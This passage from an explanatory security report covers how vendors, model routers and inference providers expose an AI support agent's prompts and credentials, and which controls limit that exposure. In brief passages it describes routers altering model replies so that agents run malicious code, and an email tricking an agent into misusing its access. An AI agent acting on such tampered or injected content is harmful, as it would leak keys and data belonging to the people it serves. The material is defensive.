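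Some prompts pass through another company's router, a service that accepts requests for many models at one address and forwards each request to a provider. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes a study of 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Every router on the way can read the prompt and any credentials in it, and one router may forward to another without the customer's knowledge. The researchers planted AWS keys in their requests, and activity on those keys traced back to 17 of the free routers. One paid router and eight free ones altered the model's replies so that an agent would run malicious code. One such case among 28 paid routers is too few to tell whether paying makes a customer safer.

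### Stolen prompts at OpenRouter's providers

OpenRouter is a commercial router that offers hundreds of models through one API key. Many of the companies that supply these models are inference providers, which run models on their own servers, often ones that others developed. OpenRouter's *Providers* page at one point listed 67 companies.

1. The customer's software sends OpenRouter a prompt and the name of a model.
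2. OpenRouter chooses an endpoint, meaning one model as one provider serves it, that fits the customer's settings.
3. OpenRouter forwards the prompt to that provider, which runs the model.
4. The answer travels back through OpenRouter to the customer.

Unless the customer picks a provider, OpenRouter decides which company receives the text. A customer can also ask for zero data retention (ZDR), which OpenRouter defines as no routine storage after processing. It doesn't count temporary copies in a provider's memory as retention. OpenRouter applies the setting by considering only endpoints that have a ZDR policy, so the setting selects providers by what they have promised and can't make them delete the text. OpenRouter says enterprise accounts use only ZDR endpoints by default, while self-serve accounts also allow a looser tier called Safety Retention.

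#### What Dragos found with planted secrets

Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tested where prompts went. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts that contained unique web links and credentials. Each link or credential appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have read that prompt or a copy. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers since mid-July at the earliest, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them.

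In the largest theft, the attackers took about 200 AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in one request to one provider, so any use of a key showed which provider it had been stolen from and when. The attackers had copied every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. Some of the stolen keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived. No retention policy could have prevented this, because the attackers copied the requests before the provider had anything to delete.

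The attackers tested some of the keys within hours and went on to make tens of thousands of calls to AWS. They listed stored files, searched for more secrets and tried to add users to keep their access. The Drift attackers had used support cases in much the same way. Real customers' prompts passed through the same servers, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

Nobody has established how many customers lost data. The method detects only people who use the secrets they find, so it would miss a thief who read the furniture company's complaints but ignored the links. The count of three breached providers is therefore a minimum.

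Some sellers on a marketplace for AI inference obtained prompts without breaking in. They offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected whatever customers sent. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them. The same seller also tested several planted AWS keys, one of which had come through a different router that was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace.

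A Chinese AI lab that Dragos does not name opened the links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection", so the marking made no visible difference. The same thing happened when Dragos sent prompts to American companies that host the lab's models. Opening a link does not prove that the lab stored the prompt, since an automatic check could open it during processing. A different test gave better evidence of storage, because somebody posted a planted link in a Chinese workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it had a copy of the whole prompt.

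#### Why 125 endpoints lost their ZDR status

On 22 November OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers from its platform, taken 125 endpoints off its ZDR list and notified all potentially affected customers. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, some of the 125 were taken off the list only as a precaution until they pass validation, so removal doesn't by itself show that an endpoint violated its ZDR commitment. OpenRouter is also adopting Dragos's method so it can check where providers forward requests.

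Network Security Magazine reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three providers. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* does name them and gives each one's explanation, drawing on OpenRouter's statement and the news site BleepingComputer.

| Provider | Its explanation | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a repository credential on GitHub, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
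| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax's own API | 28 May to 11 November |

Phala's dates fit the thefts that Dragos traced to late October. Novita describes a mistake, not a break-in, so the three providers that OpenRouter removed may not be the three that attackers broke into. OpenRouter's own list had labeled Novita ZDR. A fourth provider, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models after an incident at another company. At Together AI, an exposed credential led to data loss, the reverse of what happened to the planted AWS keys.

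### Confidential computing at NEAR AI

Confidential computing uses hardware, rather than a vendor's promise, to protect data. The processor keeps a program and its data in an enclave, an isolated environment that the machine's owner can't read. NEAR AI, the AI arm of the NEAR Protocol cryptocurrency project, runs models this way.

The Block reports that in November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program that NEAR AI used to run its models. The flaw let the attacker run code on one server, inside the protected environment, where text must be readable for the model to process it. On 8 November the attacker could have seen requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

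NEAR AI says confidential computing guards against the operator and the host, neither of which was the attacker here. The incident therefore doesn't show that the technique fails at its main purpose. The attacker got more from systems that lacked this protection. On an older service outside the confidential environment, 18 agents lost their chat history, settings and logs. The attacker could read logs containing two cloud customers' API keys, and downloaded account details for about 100 users. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened stored private chats or uploaded files.

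### Account data at a vendor's own vendor

The OpenRouter and NEAR AI cases concern text that customers knowingly sent. Data about OpenAI's API customers also leaked through Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its API website. In November 2025 an attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset about those customers.

The dataset included names on API accounts, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, and OpenAI's organisation and user IDs. *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* (Shrivastava, 2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, customers lost no prompts, chats, usage data, passwords, API keys or payment details, and did not need to replace their keys.

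The data is still useful to a fraudster. Knutsson, a Fox News columnist, considers the organisation identifiers the most dangerous part, because a fake billing alert that includes the correct one is hard to dismiss. If the furniture company's manager received such an alert and typed her API key into the page it linked to, the fraudster would get the key after all.

Shrivastava writes that Mixpanel told OpenAI about the intrusion on 9 November and gave it the affected dataset on 25 November. Knutsson instead dates the attack to 8 November, the export to 9 November, and the first notice to OpenAI to 25 November. In both accounts, about 16 days passed before OpenAI received the data that identified the affected customers and could notify them. OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services. The customers could not have done this themselves, and many had probably never heard of Mixpanel.

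### Suspension, withdrawal and new terms

NEAR AI paused access to its cloud service while it investigated, which also cut off customers whose data the attacker never saw. A provider can also suspend a single customer, for instance after a thief misuses that customer's key. Either suspension can stop an agent without warning.

Vendors give more notice when they retire old models. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5, o3 and four related models would leave its API on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). After that date, requests for these models return an error. Versions that customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own examples, stop working the same day. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input and 2.5 times as much for output, although TecAdmin suggests trying a cheaper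 model first.

From 1 December 2026, Google routes requests for two retired models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to newer models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's program keeps running, but its answers, speed and cost may change. For an agent that promises refunds, an error might be safer, because staff would notice it at once.

A vendor can also change its terms while the service continues. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required businesses that use its Claude Fable 5 model to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. A furniture company that had promised its customers zero retention would have had to change that promise or switch models. In August, Anthropic confirmed that it would soften the rule by letting companies with zero-retention terms keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Axios' *OpenAI previews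 zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a zero-retention system that OpenAI was testing. It looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers.

#### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI supplied models to the Cursor code editor under a custom contract. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026, and on 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end the contract, proposing 12 November as the cut-off. OpenAI explains in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it had only a limited time to cancel after a change of control. It says it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts with OpenAI before. It also said it would not give Cursor any future models.

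OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed but less than half of what it gives customers when it retires a model. Developers who used Cursor were not parties to the contract and could do nothing about the dispute.

The cut-off never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the editor Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement covers the GPT-6 models, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. The agreement contains stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models, but neither company has published them, and OpenAI has not explained why it changed its decision.

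A team that spent October moving off OpenAI's models in Cursor didn't need to, but it couldn't have known that then. Access could have ended at any time during the 20 days after the proposed cut-off.

According to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), developers could have continued to use supported OpenAI models in the editor with their own API keys. Each of those keys would have been a new third-party NHI, and using them would have restored only part of the service, since several of Cursor's features work only with models that Cursor supplies (Popular AI, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, 2026).

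### Adding a second provider

The furniture company can protect itself against a cut-off by opening an account with a second model provider. If the first becomes unavailable, the agent sends its prompts to the second. For the switch to happen automatically, the agent platform has to hold both API keys, so a break-in like the one at OpenCode Console could expose both. After the switch, the second provider also receives customers' complaints and keeps them under its own terms.

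| Arrangement | If the main provider stops | Model keys on the platform | Who receives the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | The agent stops | One | That provider |
| A second provider as a standby | The agent switches | Two | The second provider only during an outage |
| Work split between two providers | The agent uses the other | Two | Both, every day |
| A router with its default pool | The router tries another provider | One | The router and any provider it chooses |

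Using a router requires the fewest keys, but it makes it hardest to list who receives the data, and the agent stops if the router itself fails. Network Security Magazine advises customers to choose providers explicitly and to avoid reseller marketplaces for sensitive work. Each provider the company rules out gives the router one fewer to fall back on. Providers usually keep each account's cached prompts separate, but OpenRouter's customers share the credentials it uses to reach those providers. *CacheProbe* investigates whether those customers also share a cache, which could let one of them learn from response times what another had sent.

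A backup provider helps only if it does not depend on the primary one. While Novita was sending some requests to MiniMax's own API, a customer using Novita as a backup for MiniMax could have lost both at once.

If a company's complaints can wait until morning, the best compromise is probably a standby that a person switches on. The manager opens the second account in advance, keeps its key off the agent platform, and uses invented complaints to test the agent with the second provider. That provider then receives no customer data before an outage, and an intruder on the platform finds only one model key. A company that must answer within minutes can't wait for the manager, so it has to store the second key on the platform and accept the extra risk.

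## Estimating the exposure that vendors add

Storing a second model key on the agent platform gives an intruder one more thing to take, though it doesn't make a break-in there more likely. To compare its vendors, a company has to estimate how likely each one is to be breached and how much damage an intruder could do from there. The damage is easier to estimate, because most of the relevant facts are inside the company.

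### Mapping what a credential reaches

The furniture company can draw its connections as a graph, with arrows joining points (called nodes) that represent vendors, credentials and systems. An arrow runs from a vendor to each credential it holds, from a credential to each system it opens, and from a system to each credential that someone could find in it. A credential's reach is every node a thief can get to by following the arrows from it.

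The company can work out what a breach at one vendor would expose in four steps:

1. List the credentials the vendor holds.
2. Add every system those credentials open.
3. Search those systems for other credentials, and add any that still work.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new turns up.

Suppose the support mailbox contains an API key that a fabric supplier emailed in 2022, and the key still opens the supplier's ordering system. The agent platform can then reach that system, as well as everything the platform's own credentials open. Suppose the courier holds only one token, which opens a list of delivery addresses. A breach at the courier may be just as likely as one at the agent platform, but it would expose far less. If the supplier revokes the old key, nobody who can read the mailbox can use it to reach the ordering system.

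Computers often contain more credentials than their owners realise. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyses data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in which poisoned npm packages copied secrets from the machines that installed them. Across 6,943 machines, GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so a developer who deleted one copy would usually leave others behind. More than half of the machines were automated build servers rather than developers' own computers.

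Credentials also collect in chat and ticketing tools. Of the leaks GitGuardian recorded inside organisations in 2025, 28% happened entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. It rated 57% of these critical, compared with 44% of the leaks found only in code. The furniture company should therefore search its chat history as carefully as its mailbox.

Any such map shows only the minimum reach. Vercel's map would probably have left out Context.ai, because an employee had set up that connection independently. Attackers can also create access that the map doesn't show. Cloud Security Alliance reports that the Drift attackers created at least one new user account in early September, which could have let them back in after the stolen tokens stopped working.

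### The chance of at least one breach

Let p be the chance that attackers breach a particular vendor within a year. The chance that the vendor gets through the year safely is 1 − p. If breaches at different vendors are independent, multiplying these figures gives the chance that every vendor is safe, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one breach:

**Chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

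Suppose the furniture company has 20 vendors and each has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. All the figures in this calculation are illustrative. The chance that all 20 are safe is 0.98^20, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one breach. Adding up the risks would give 40%, which is too high because it counts a year with two breaches twice.

Halving the number of vendors reduces the chance to about 18%, and so does halving the risk at each of the 20. The company can drop ten vendors on its own, but to lower the risk at each one, it has to either switch to a safer vendor or ask the current one to improve its security.

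Vendor breaches are probably not independent, because many vendors rent servers from the same few companies. Suppose ten of the 20 vendors run on one host, which has its own 2% chance of a breach that would expose all ten. The chance of at least one breach rises only to about 35%, as if the company had added a 21st vendor. But the chance of losing ten or more credentials in the same year rises from less than one in 600 billion to at least 2%.

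| Arrangement, with one credential per vendor | Chance of at least one breach | Average credentials lost per year | Most that one break-in can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 vendors at 2% | 33% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 10 vendors at 2% | 18% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 20 vendors at 1% | 18% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 20 vendors at 2%, ten of them also exposed to a shared host at 2% | 35% | 0.6 | 10 |
| Ten vendors at 2%, and ten whose only risk is a shared host at 2% | 20% | 0.4 | 10 |

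The last row shows that the chance of a breach can be a misleading measure. Compared with 20 independent vendors, that chance falls from 33% to 20% while the average loss stays the same. The company would have more years without a breach, but in a bad year it could lose half its vendor credentials.

Some hosts in agent pipelines serve many vendors. GitGuardian found a flaw in Smithery, a service that lists and hosts MCP servers. The flaw exposed a token that an attacker could have used to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. A company that used ten of those servers might have listed ten separate vendors without noticing that they shared a host.

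### What a stolen model key can cost

A stolen model key has a simpler cost, because the provider charges for each use:

**Loss = the lesser of the spending cap and (hourly spend × exposure window)**

If a thief spends $40 an hour for 30 hours, the loss is $1,200. If the provider enforced a $200 cap, the loss would be $200. The thief would reach that cap after five hours, so revoking the key after that would save money only if the cap later reset.

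The cap has to block requests, because if it only sends an email, the loss is still $1,200. A monthly cap also resets, so a theft that runs past the end of the month could cost $400. Once the thief uses up the allowance, the company's own agent can't use the model either, unless the company raises the cap or the agent has a separate allowance.

The hourly rate matters most when there is no cap. The victims in Google's research who lost over $100,000 in a day lost an average of more than $4,000 an hour, and at that rate 30 hours would cost about $125,000. Multiplying the hourly rate by the whole exposure window can overstate the loss, because thieves may leave a key almost idle for days before using it heavily.

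Nobody can put a similar cap on data loss. A model provider can track a customer's spending and refuse the next request, but no service can measure the harm from a copied record. Cutting Drift's connection did not recover the support cases that the attackers had already copied from Cloudflare. A limit on exports would reduce the number of records lost but not the harm each could cause, since one email containing a database password may do more damage than thousands of order confirmations. Some of the harm also falls on other people. Security Point Break's *The Identity Industry Found a Better Customer* (2026) observes that people in the records stolen through Drift had nothing they could replace, although the machines got new credentials.

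IBM put the average cost of a data breach at $6 million in 2026, up from $4.99 million a year earlier, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The furniture company shouldn't use that average in its own estimate, because its costs depend on which records it holds and how many. But the figure suggests that losing the database token could cost far more than losing a capped model key, even if the same vendor holds both.

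### What Verizon's breach figures can tell a company

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) provides the best-known statistic on vendor breaches: third parties were involved in 48% of breaches in a dataset of more than 22,000 from October 2024 to November 2025. This figure can't replace the illustrative 2% because the formula needs the share of vendors that suffer a breach in a year, and the dataset doesn't include vendors that had no breaches.

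Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) takes its headline from the increase in the share of breaches that involved a vendor, from 30% to 48%. That increase does not mean the average vendor became 60% more likely to be breached, because the share would also rise if companies became better at preventing breaches that involved no vendor.

Verizon's definition of third-party involvement is much broader than NHI3. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* lists three kinds of case:

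- Attackers exploit a weakness in a vendor's product that the victim runs.
- Attackers break into a vendor that stores the victim's data.
- Attackers break into a vendor and use its connection to get into the victim's systems.

Stolen vendor credentials belong mainly in the last group, where Nudge Security also places the Vercel breach. Alex Pinto, who leads Verizon's research, explained in Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) that the total includes software flaws because a company's choice of vendor affects whether it is vulnerable. Including them is reasonable for studying dependence on vendors, but it means the share of breaches that involved a vendor-held credential may be much lower than 48%. The groups also overlap, and Expert Insights notes that Verizon cites the Drift thefts as an example.

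The share also varies by industry, from 32% in healthcare to 61% in manufacturing. Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes affect such comparisons, so these figures don't establish that a manufacturer's vendors are twice as dangerous as a hospital's.

Verizon's data on how quickly security problems are fixed is more useful for comparing vendors. Only 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or misconfigured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. They resolved half of these problems within a month, but took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions. These delays suggest that some vendors are much riskier than others.

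Suppose five of the furniture company's 20 vendors have a 5% risk and the other 15 have a 1% risk. The average is still 2%, and the chance of at least one breach is still about 33%. Dropping the five riskiest vendors would cut that chance to 14%, while dropping five of the safer ones would cut it only to 30%. A company that can't measure p precisely can still gain a lot by identifying its riskiest vendors.

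GitGuardian found a similar concentration among consulting firms, which often hold credentials for many clients. Developers associated with 13 firms had leaked 1,834 secrets that it classed as critical or highly sensitive, and five of the firms accounted for 72% of the incidents. Those five may employ more developers, so they aren't necessarily more careless.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

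GitGuardian, which scans public code on GitHub and sells tools for finding secrets, counted a record 28.65 million new secrets in public code in 2025. That was 34% more than in 2024, mainly because there was much more code. The number of public code changes rose by 43% over the same year, so there were slightly fewer secrets per change.

The growth rate depends on a revised figure for 2024. Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later* gives the original count of 23.8 million. GitGuardian has since improved how it removes false alarms and reprocessed its data back to 2021, which lowered the 2024 count to about 21 million. The revised count makes the comparison fairer because it uses the same method for both years. Comparing the headline figures of the two reports would wrongly give an increase of only 20%.

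The number of secrets for AI services that GitGuardian found rose by 81%, to 1,275,105. Some of this growth may come from better detection, because GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services during 2025. It found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked. GitGuardian has no way to test many kinds of secret, so some of the rest may also have worked.

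The most useful finding for the exposure window comes from retesting old leaks. GitGuardian publishes the share of secrets that still work, by year of detection:

| Year of detection | Share still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

In January 2026, GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022. One heading in its report omits the restriction to confirmed secrets and gives 64% as the share of all secrets leaked in 2022 that still work. Applying this rate to the 28.65 million secrets found in 2025 would give about 18 million working credentials, which the data doesn't support.

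Owners have replaced only a few more secrets in the older groups than in the newer ones. If owners in all the groups behaved alike, most replacements happen within about a year, and a key that survives that long will probably keep working for several more years. The median exposure window for the 2022 group is already longer than three years.

Verizon's 2025 report gives a much shorter median of 94 days to fix secrets leaked on GitHub. The two companies probably studied different sets of secrets, and Verizon may have counted only leaks that somebody eventually fixed. Even in 94 days, a thief who spent $40 an hour, as in the earlier example, would run up a bill of about $90,000, although the owner would probably notice well before then.

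Both studies cover secrets that people published by mistake, so neither measures how long a token stays valid after a vendor's breach. GitGuardian's figures may still be a fair guide to how long passwords found in stolen support cases stay valid, because no vendor can revoke them all at once.

### Why the ratios disagree

Sellers of identity software often introduce the risk with a ratio of non-human to human identities. Security Point Break contrasts KPMG's figure of 80 non-human identities per human with the 25 to 50 commonly cited at a 2026 identity conference, and argues that a range so wide isn't a measurement. The full range is far wider. SecureW2 cites published ratios from 17 to 144 per human, and BetaNews' *Machine identities outnumber humans 40,000 to one* (2025) reports a figure from Sysdig, another security company.

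As with Orca Security's ratio, much of the disagreement comes from what each source counts. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) gives an average of 109 machine identities per person, or 30 without the 79 that are AI agents. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees would have 79,000 agents, which seems unlikely unless the count includes many small automated tasks.

The counting period can matter even more. Suppose the furniture company has 20 employees and one mailbox connection, whose access token the platform renews every hour. An auditor could count one connection, or 8,760 tokens over a year, which is 438 per employee. Sysdig's figure may include many such short-lived identities, but BetaNews doesn't explain how Sysdig counted.

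The number of non-human identities per person also varies with how organisations use the cloud. Silverfort's *Insecurity in the shadows* found 30 to 50 per person in organisations that mix their own servers with cloud services, and more in those that use several clouds. Silverfort studied actual environments, whereas Palo Alto Networks surveyed 2,930 security decision-makers, who may not know how many tokens their software holds.

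Repetition makes some of these numbers look more reliable than they are. PlainID's *NHI & AI-Agent Estate Calculator* multiplies a company's headcount by 45, 80 or 144, depending on its type of computing environment. A firm of 100 people could get an estimate of 4,500 or 14,400 non-human identities without anyone looking at its systems. Academic papers repeat the ratios too. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) uses "exceeding 80 to 1" in its abstract and "as high as 144 to 1" in its glossary.

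The sellers also have money at stake. Palo Alto Networks ends its report with an advertisement for its own identity product. Security Point Break notes that Oasis Security raised $120 million in early 2026 to manage access for machines and agents, and that CrowdStrike paid $627.9 million for a company in the same field. This commercial interest gives sellers a reason to prefer a broad definition, though it doesn't make their counts false.

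Neither formula uses the ratio. The number of vendors affects the chance of a breach, while the reach and lifetime of their credentials affect the damage. If the furniture company replaced one permanent API key with tokens that expire after an hour, a yearly count of its non-human identities would rise by thousands, even though a stolen credential would be much less useful to an attacker.

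## Limiting what a vendor's credential can do

Replacing a permanent key with hourly tokens makes a stolen credential less useful. A company can also limit what the credential permits, how much it can spend and where it works, or have the service check that the caller is the vendor that received it. Most of these controls depend on what the service that accepts the credential supports. For example, the furniture company can restrict a mailbox token to one internet address only if the email provider offers that option.

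### Narrower permissions

A narrower scope limits what someone can do with a stolen token. If no available scope is narrow enough, the furniture company could copy customers' messages into a second mailbox and connect the agent to that one instead, so that the agent can't reach the fabric supplier's old API key. The agent would then miss any promise that a colleague made from another address, so a person would have to handle complaints involving those promises.

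A company can also limit when access exists. Kurtz and Krawiecka define just-in-time provisioning as granting access when a task needs it and revoking it when the task ends. If an agent has no access between tasks, an attacker who copies the platform's stored tokens while no task is running gets nothing from them. However, it is hard to tell whether a request for access is genuine. A company that wants complaints answered overnight has to let a program decide, and an intruder who controls the agent platform could invent a complaint to gain access.

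A narrow scope doesn't protect sensitive data that falls within it. If a Drift customer's chatbot needed to read support cases, a token limited to support cases would still have exposed the passwords in them.

### Separate keys and spending caps

Separate keys make it easier to trace a theft and less disruptive to revoke a key, but they also add work. If the furniture company runs three projects on each of two platforms, it has six model keys to record and replace. Separation gives little protection if all six keys have the same permissions in the same account, because a thief with any one of them could read the same uploaded files.

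The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted a similar separation in July 2026. An application that connects to MCP servers may not reuse its own login credentials with a different authorisation server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If an MCP server starts using a new authorisation server, the application has to register again.

A spending cap works best over a short period. Suppose the support agent costs $30 on its busiest day, and the company caps spending at $60 a day. At $4,000 an hour, the rate at which some of Google's victims lost money, a thief would reach the cap in less than a minute. A theft that went unnoticed for 30 days would cost $1,800. A monthly cap of $1,800 would allow the same total loss, but the thief could spend it all in the first half hour. The daily cap also makes the theft easier to notice, because the agent would stop working every day.

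A low cap can also stop the agent during legitimate use. If a faulty batch of tables triples the number of complaints, the agent may reach the cap when customers need it most.

### Restricting where and how long a credential works

A network restriction makes the service accept a credential only from approved internet addresses. This control kept the Drift attackers out of Okta's Salesforce data. It suits vendors well because their servers can use the same few addresses for months, whereas employees' addresses change when they travel.

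The vendor has to tell its customers which addresses it uses and warn them before it changes any, or the agent will stop working. Some vendors run on rented cloud servers whose addresses change all the time. Approving the cloud company's whole range would also approve any servers that attackers rent there. The restriction also fails against an intruder who sends requests from the vendor's own servers, because those requests come from an approved address.

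Short-lived access tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen token, but a few minutes may be enough. The attackers took the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, so a token that lasted five minutes would have been sufficient if they had stolen it just before the export. Short lifetimes help more against a thief who collects tokens to use or sell later.

Short token lifetimes also do little if the thief can renew the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens and requires refresh-token rotation for public clients, which are applications with no secret of their own, such as a program on a laptop. With rotation, each refresh token works once, and the service returns a new one with the next access token. If a thief uses a copied refresh token first, the real application will later present the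 same token. The service can recognise the second use as a sign of theft and cancel the connection. It may not detect the theft for some time if the real application rarely runs or has shut down.

A service can issue access tokens without refresh tokens. The user then has to approve the connection again whenever the access token expires. This is reasonable for a tool she uses at her desk, but the support agent would stop working if its token expired overnight.

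### Sender-constrained tokens

All the controls so far leave the token as a bearer credential. With a sender-constrained token, the service also requires proof that the caller has a particular private key.

A private key is one half of a pair. Its owner uses it to sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define one way of using such a pair with OAuth. If the furniture company's email provider supported it, the connection would work like this:

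1. The agent platform creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When it asks the email provider for an access token, it attaches a DPoP proof, a short statement signed with the private key. The proof includes the public key.
3. The provider checks the signature and ties the new access token to that public key.
4. For every mail request, the platform signs a new proof. It covers the type of request, the address it goes to, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token (a fingerprint calculated from it).
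5. The mail server checks the signature and confirms that the proof matches the request and the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and that its public key is the one tied to the token. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

Someone who copies only the access token can't complete the fourth step. Copying an old proof as well helps very little, because the proof works only briefly and for one type of request to one address. The server can also record each identifier and reject a second use, though Fett and colleagues concede that this may not be feasible for a service that runs on many machines that don't share records.

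Mutual TLS does a similar job while two computers set up an encrypted connection. Normally only the server presents a certificate, a document that links a name to a public key.

1. The platform presents a certificate of its own to the email provider's login server and proves that it has the matching private key.
2. The login server issues an access token that contains the certificate's fingerprint.
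3. The platform connects to the mail server with the same certificate and proves again that it has the key.
4. The mail server compares the certificate with the fingerprint in the token, and refuses the request if they differ.

Mutual TLS protects the whole message, whereas a DPoP proof doesn't cover the message's contents. But mutual TLS relies on certificates, which are awkward to use in web browsers, and this is one reason Fett and colleagues developed DPoP. Either method works only if both the vendor and the service support it. With DPoP, the application also has to sign a proof for every request, and it should sign a new one when it retries a failed request.

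#### When the attacker is inside the vendor

Sender-constraining a token protects against copying but much less against an intruder in the vendor's live system. If the private key is in an ordinary file next to the tokens, the intruder can copy both. The vendor can prevent the key from being copied by keeping it in a secure hardware chip that signs data on request but never releases the key. The intruder can still ask the chip for signatures, and Fett and colleagues accept that such an attacker can keep making valid requests while the client is online.

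This still makes the attack harder, because the intruder has to keep working through the vendor's system. The vendor may notice the intruder there and can end the access by shutting the system down. If the tokens stolen from Context.ai had required signatures from a key that couldn't leave its servers, the company's shutdown in March 2026 would have made the tokens useless.

An intruder with brief access could also sign proofs dated in the future and use them later. A service can prevent this by sending the client an unpredictable value and requiring it in each new proof. Even without this value, each proof for a mail request works only with an access token that existed when the intruder signed the proof.

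Refresh tokens are a bigger gap for hosted agent platforms. DPoP ties a refresh token to the key pair only when the application is a public client. A thief who copied a platform's refresh token and client secret could therefore use them to get an access token tied to a new key pair. DPoP allows a platform to prove its identity with a private key instead of a client secret, and keeping that key in secure hardware can close the gap.

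### Workload identity

The agent platform's programs also have to identify themselves, and many do so with a permanent cloud key stored in a settings file. Workload identity removes the need for that key because a trusted system confirms the identity of each workload, or running program.

1. The system that runs the program checks facts about it, such as which machine it is on and which account started it.
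2. It gives the program a short-lived signed statement of those facts.
3. The program sends the statement to the cloud service it wants to use.
4. The cloud service checks the signature and compares the facts with a rule the company set up earlier, such as "only the support agent in the live system".
5. If they match, the service returns a credential that expires soon, perhaps within an hour.

With workload identity federation, a service accepts a statement signed by another organisation instead of a permanent key, so an attacker who copies the source code or settings finds no such key. If a key in Salesloft's code led the intruder to Drift's servers, federation could have stopped the attack before it reached any customer's token.

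The best-known standard for these statements is SPIFFE. Otsuka and colleagues rate it ready for production, but say it covers only identity and leaves authorisation to other systems. They add that it can prove which process is making a request but can't guarantee what the process will do next. If a customer's email tricks the support agent into misusing its access, the agent's signed statement will still be genuine.

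An intruder who controls the program can request new credentials in its name, much as the attackers who took over TanStack's build process could publish its packages. If the cloud service's rule is so loose that it accepts any program from a shared build service, an attacker can also get credentials by opening an account there.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining workload identity with OAuth for agents, using existing standards instead of inventing new ones. The draft's contributors work for several large companies, including Amazon, OpenAI and Okta. Such broad support may help services adopt the same methods, though the draft is informational and doesn't oblige any company to follow it.

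### Proxies that add the secret

A company can apply the principle of a credential broker to a single agent by using a proxy, a program that adds the real key to each request after the request leaves the agent. The key therefore never enters the model's context, the text the model can read.

The proxy must check where each request is going before attaching the key. Otherwise an attacker could trick the agent into contacting the attacker's server, and the proxy would send the attacker the key. The proxy also needs to run under a different account or on a different machine, because malware with the agent's permissions might otherwise read the key from the proxy's files.

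Santhanalakshmi Ganesan points out in *Agent Authenticator* (2026) that the secrets behind such proxies are still bearer tokens and that no standard governs the approach. OpenCode Console was one such proxy, which a vendor ran for many customers.

### Approval by an administrator

An organisation can require an administrator to approve an OAuth application before employees connect it. The administrator can check what access the application needs, so the decision isn't left to an employee who wants to use it. If Vercel had required approval, an administrator could have refused Context.ai's request for "Allow All" access.

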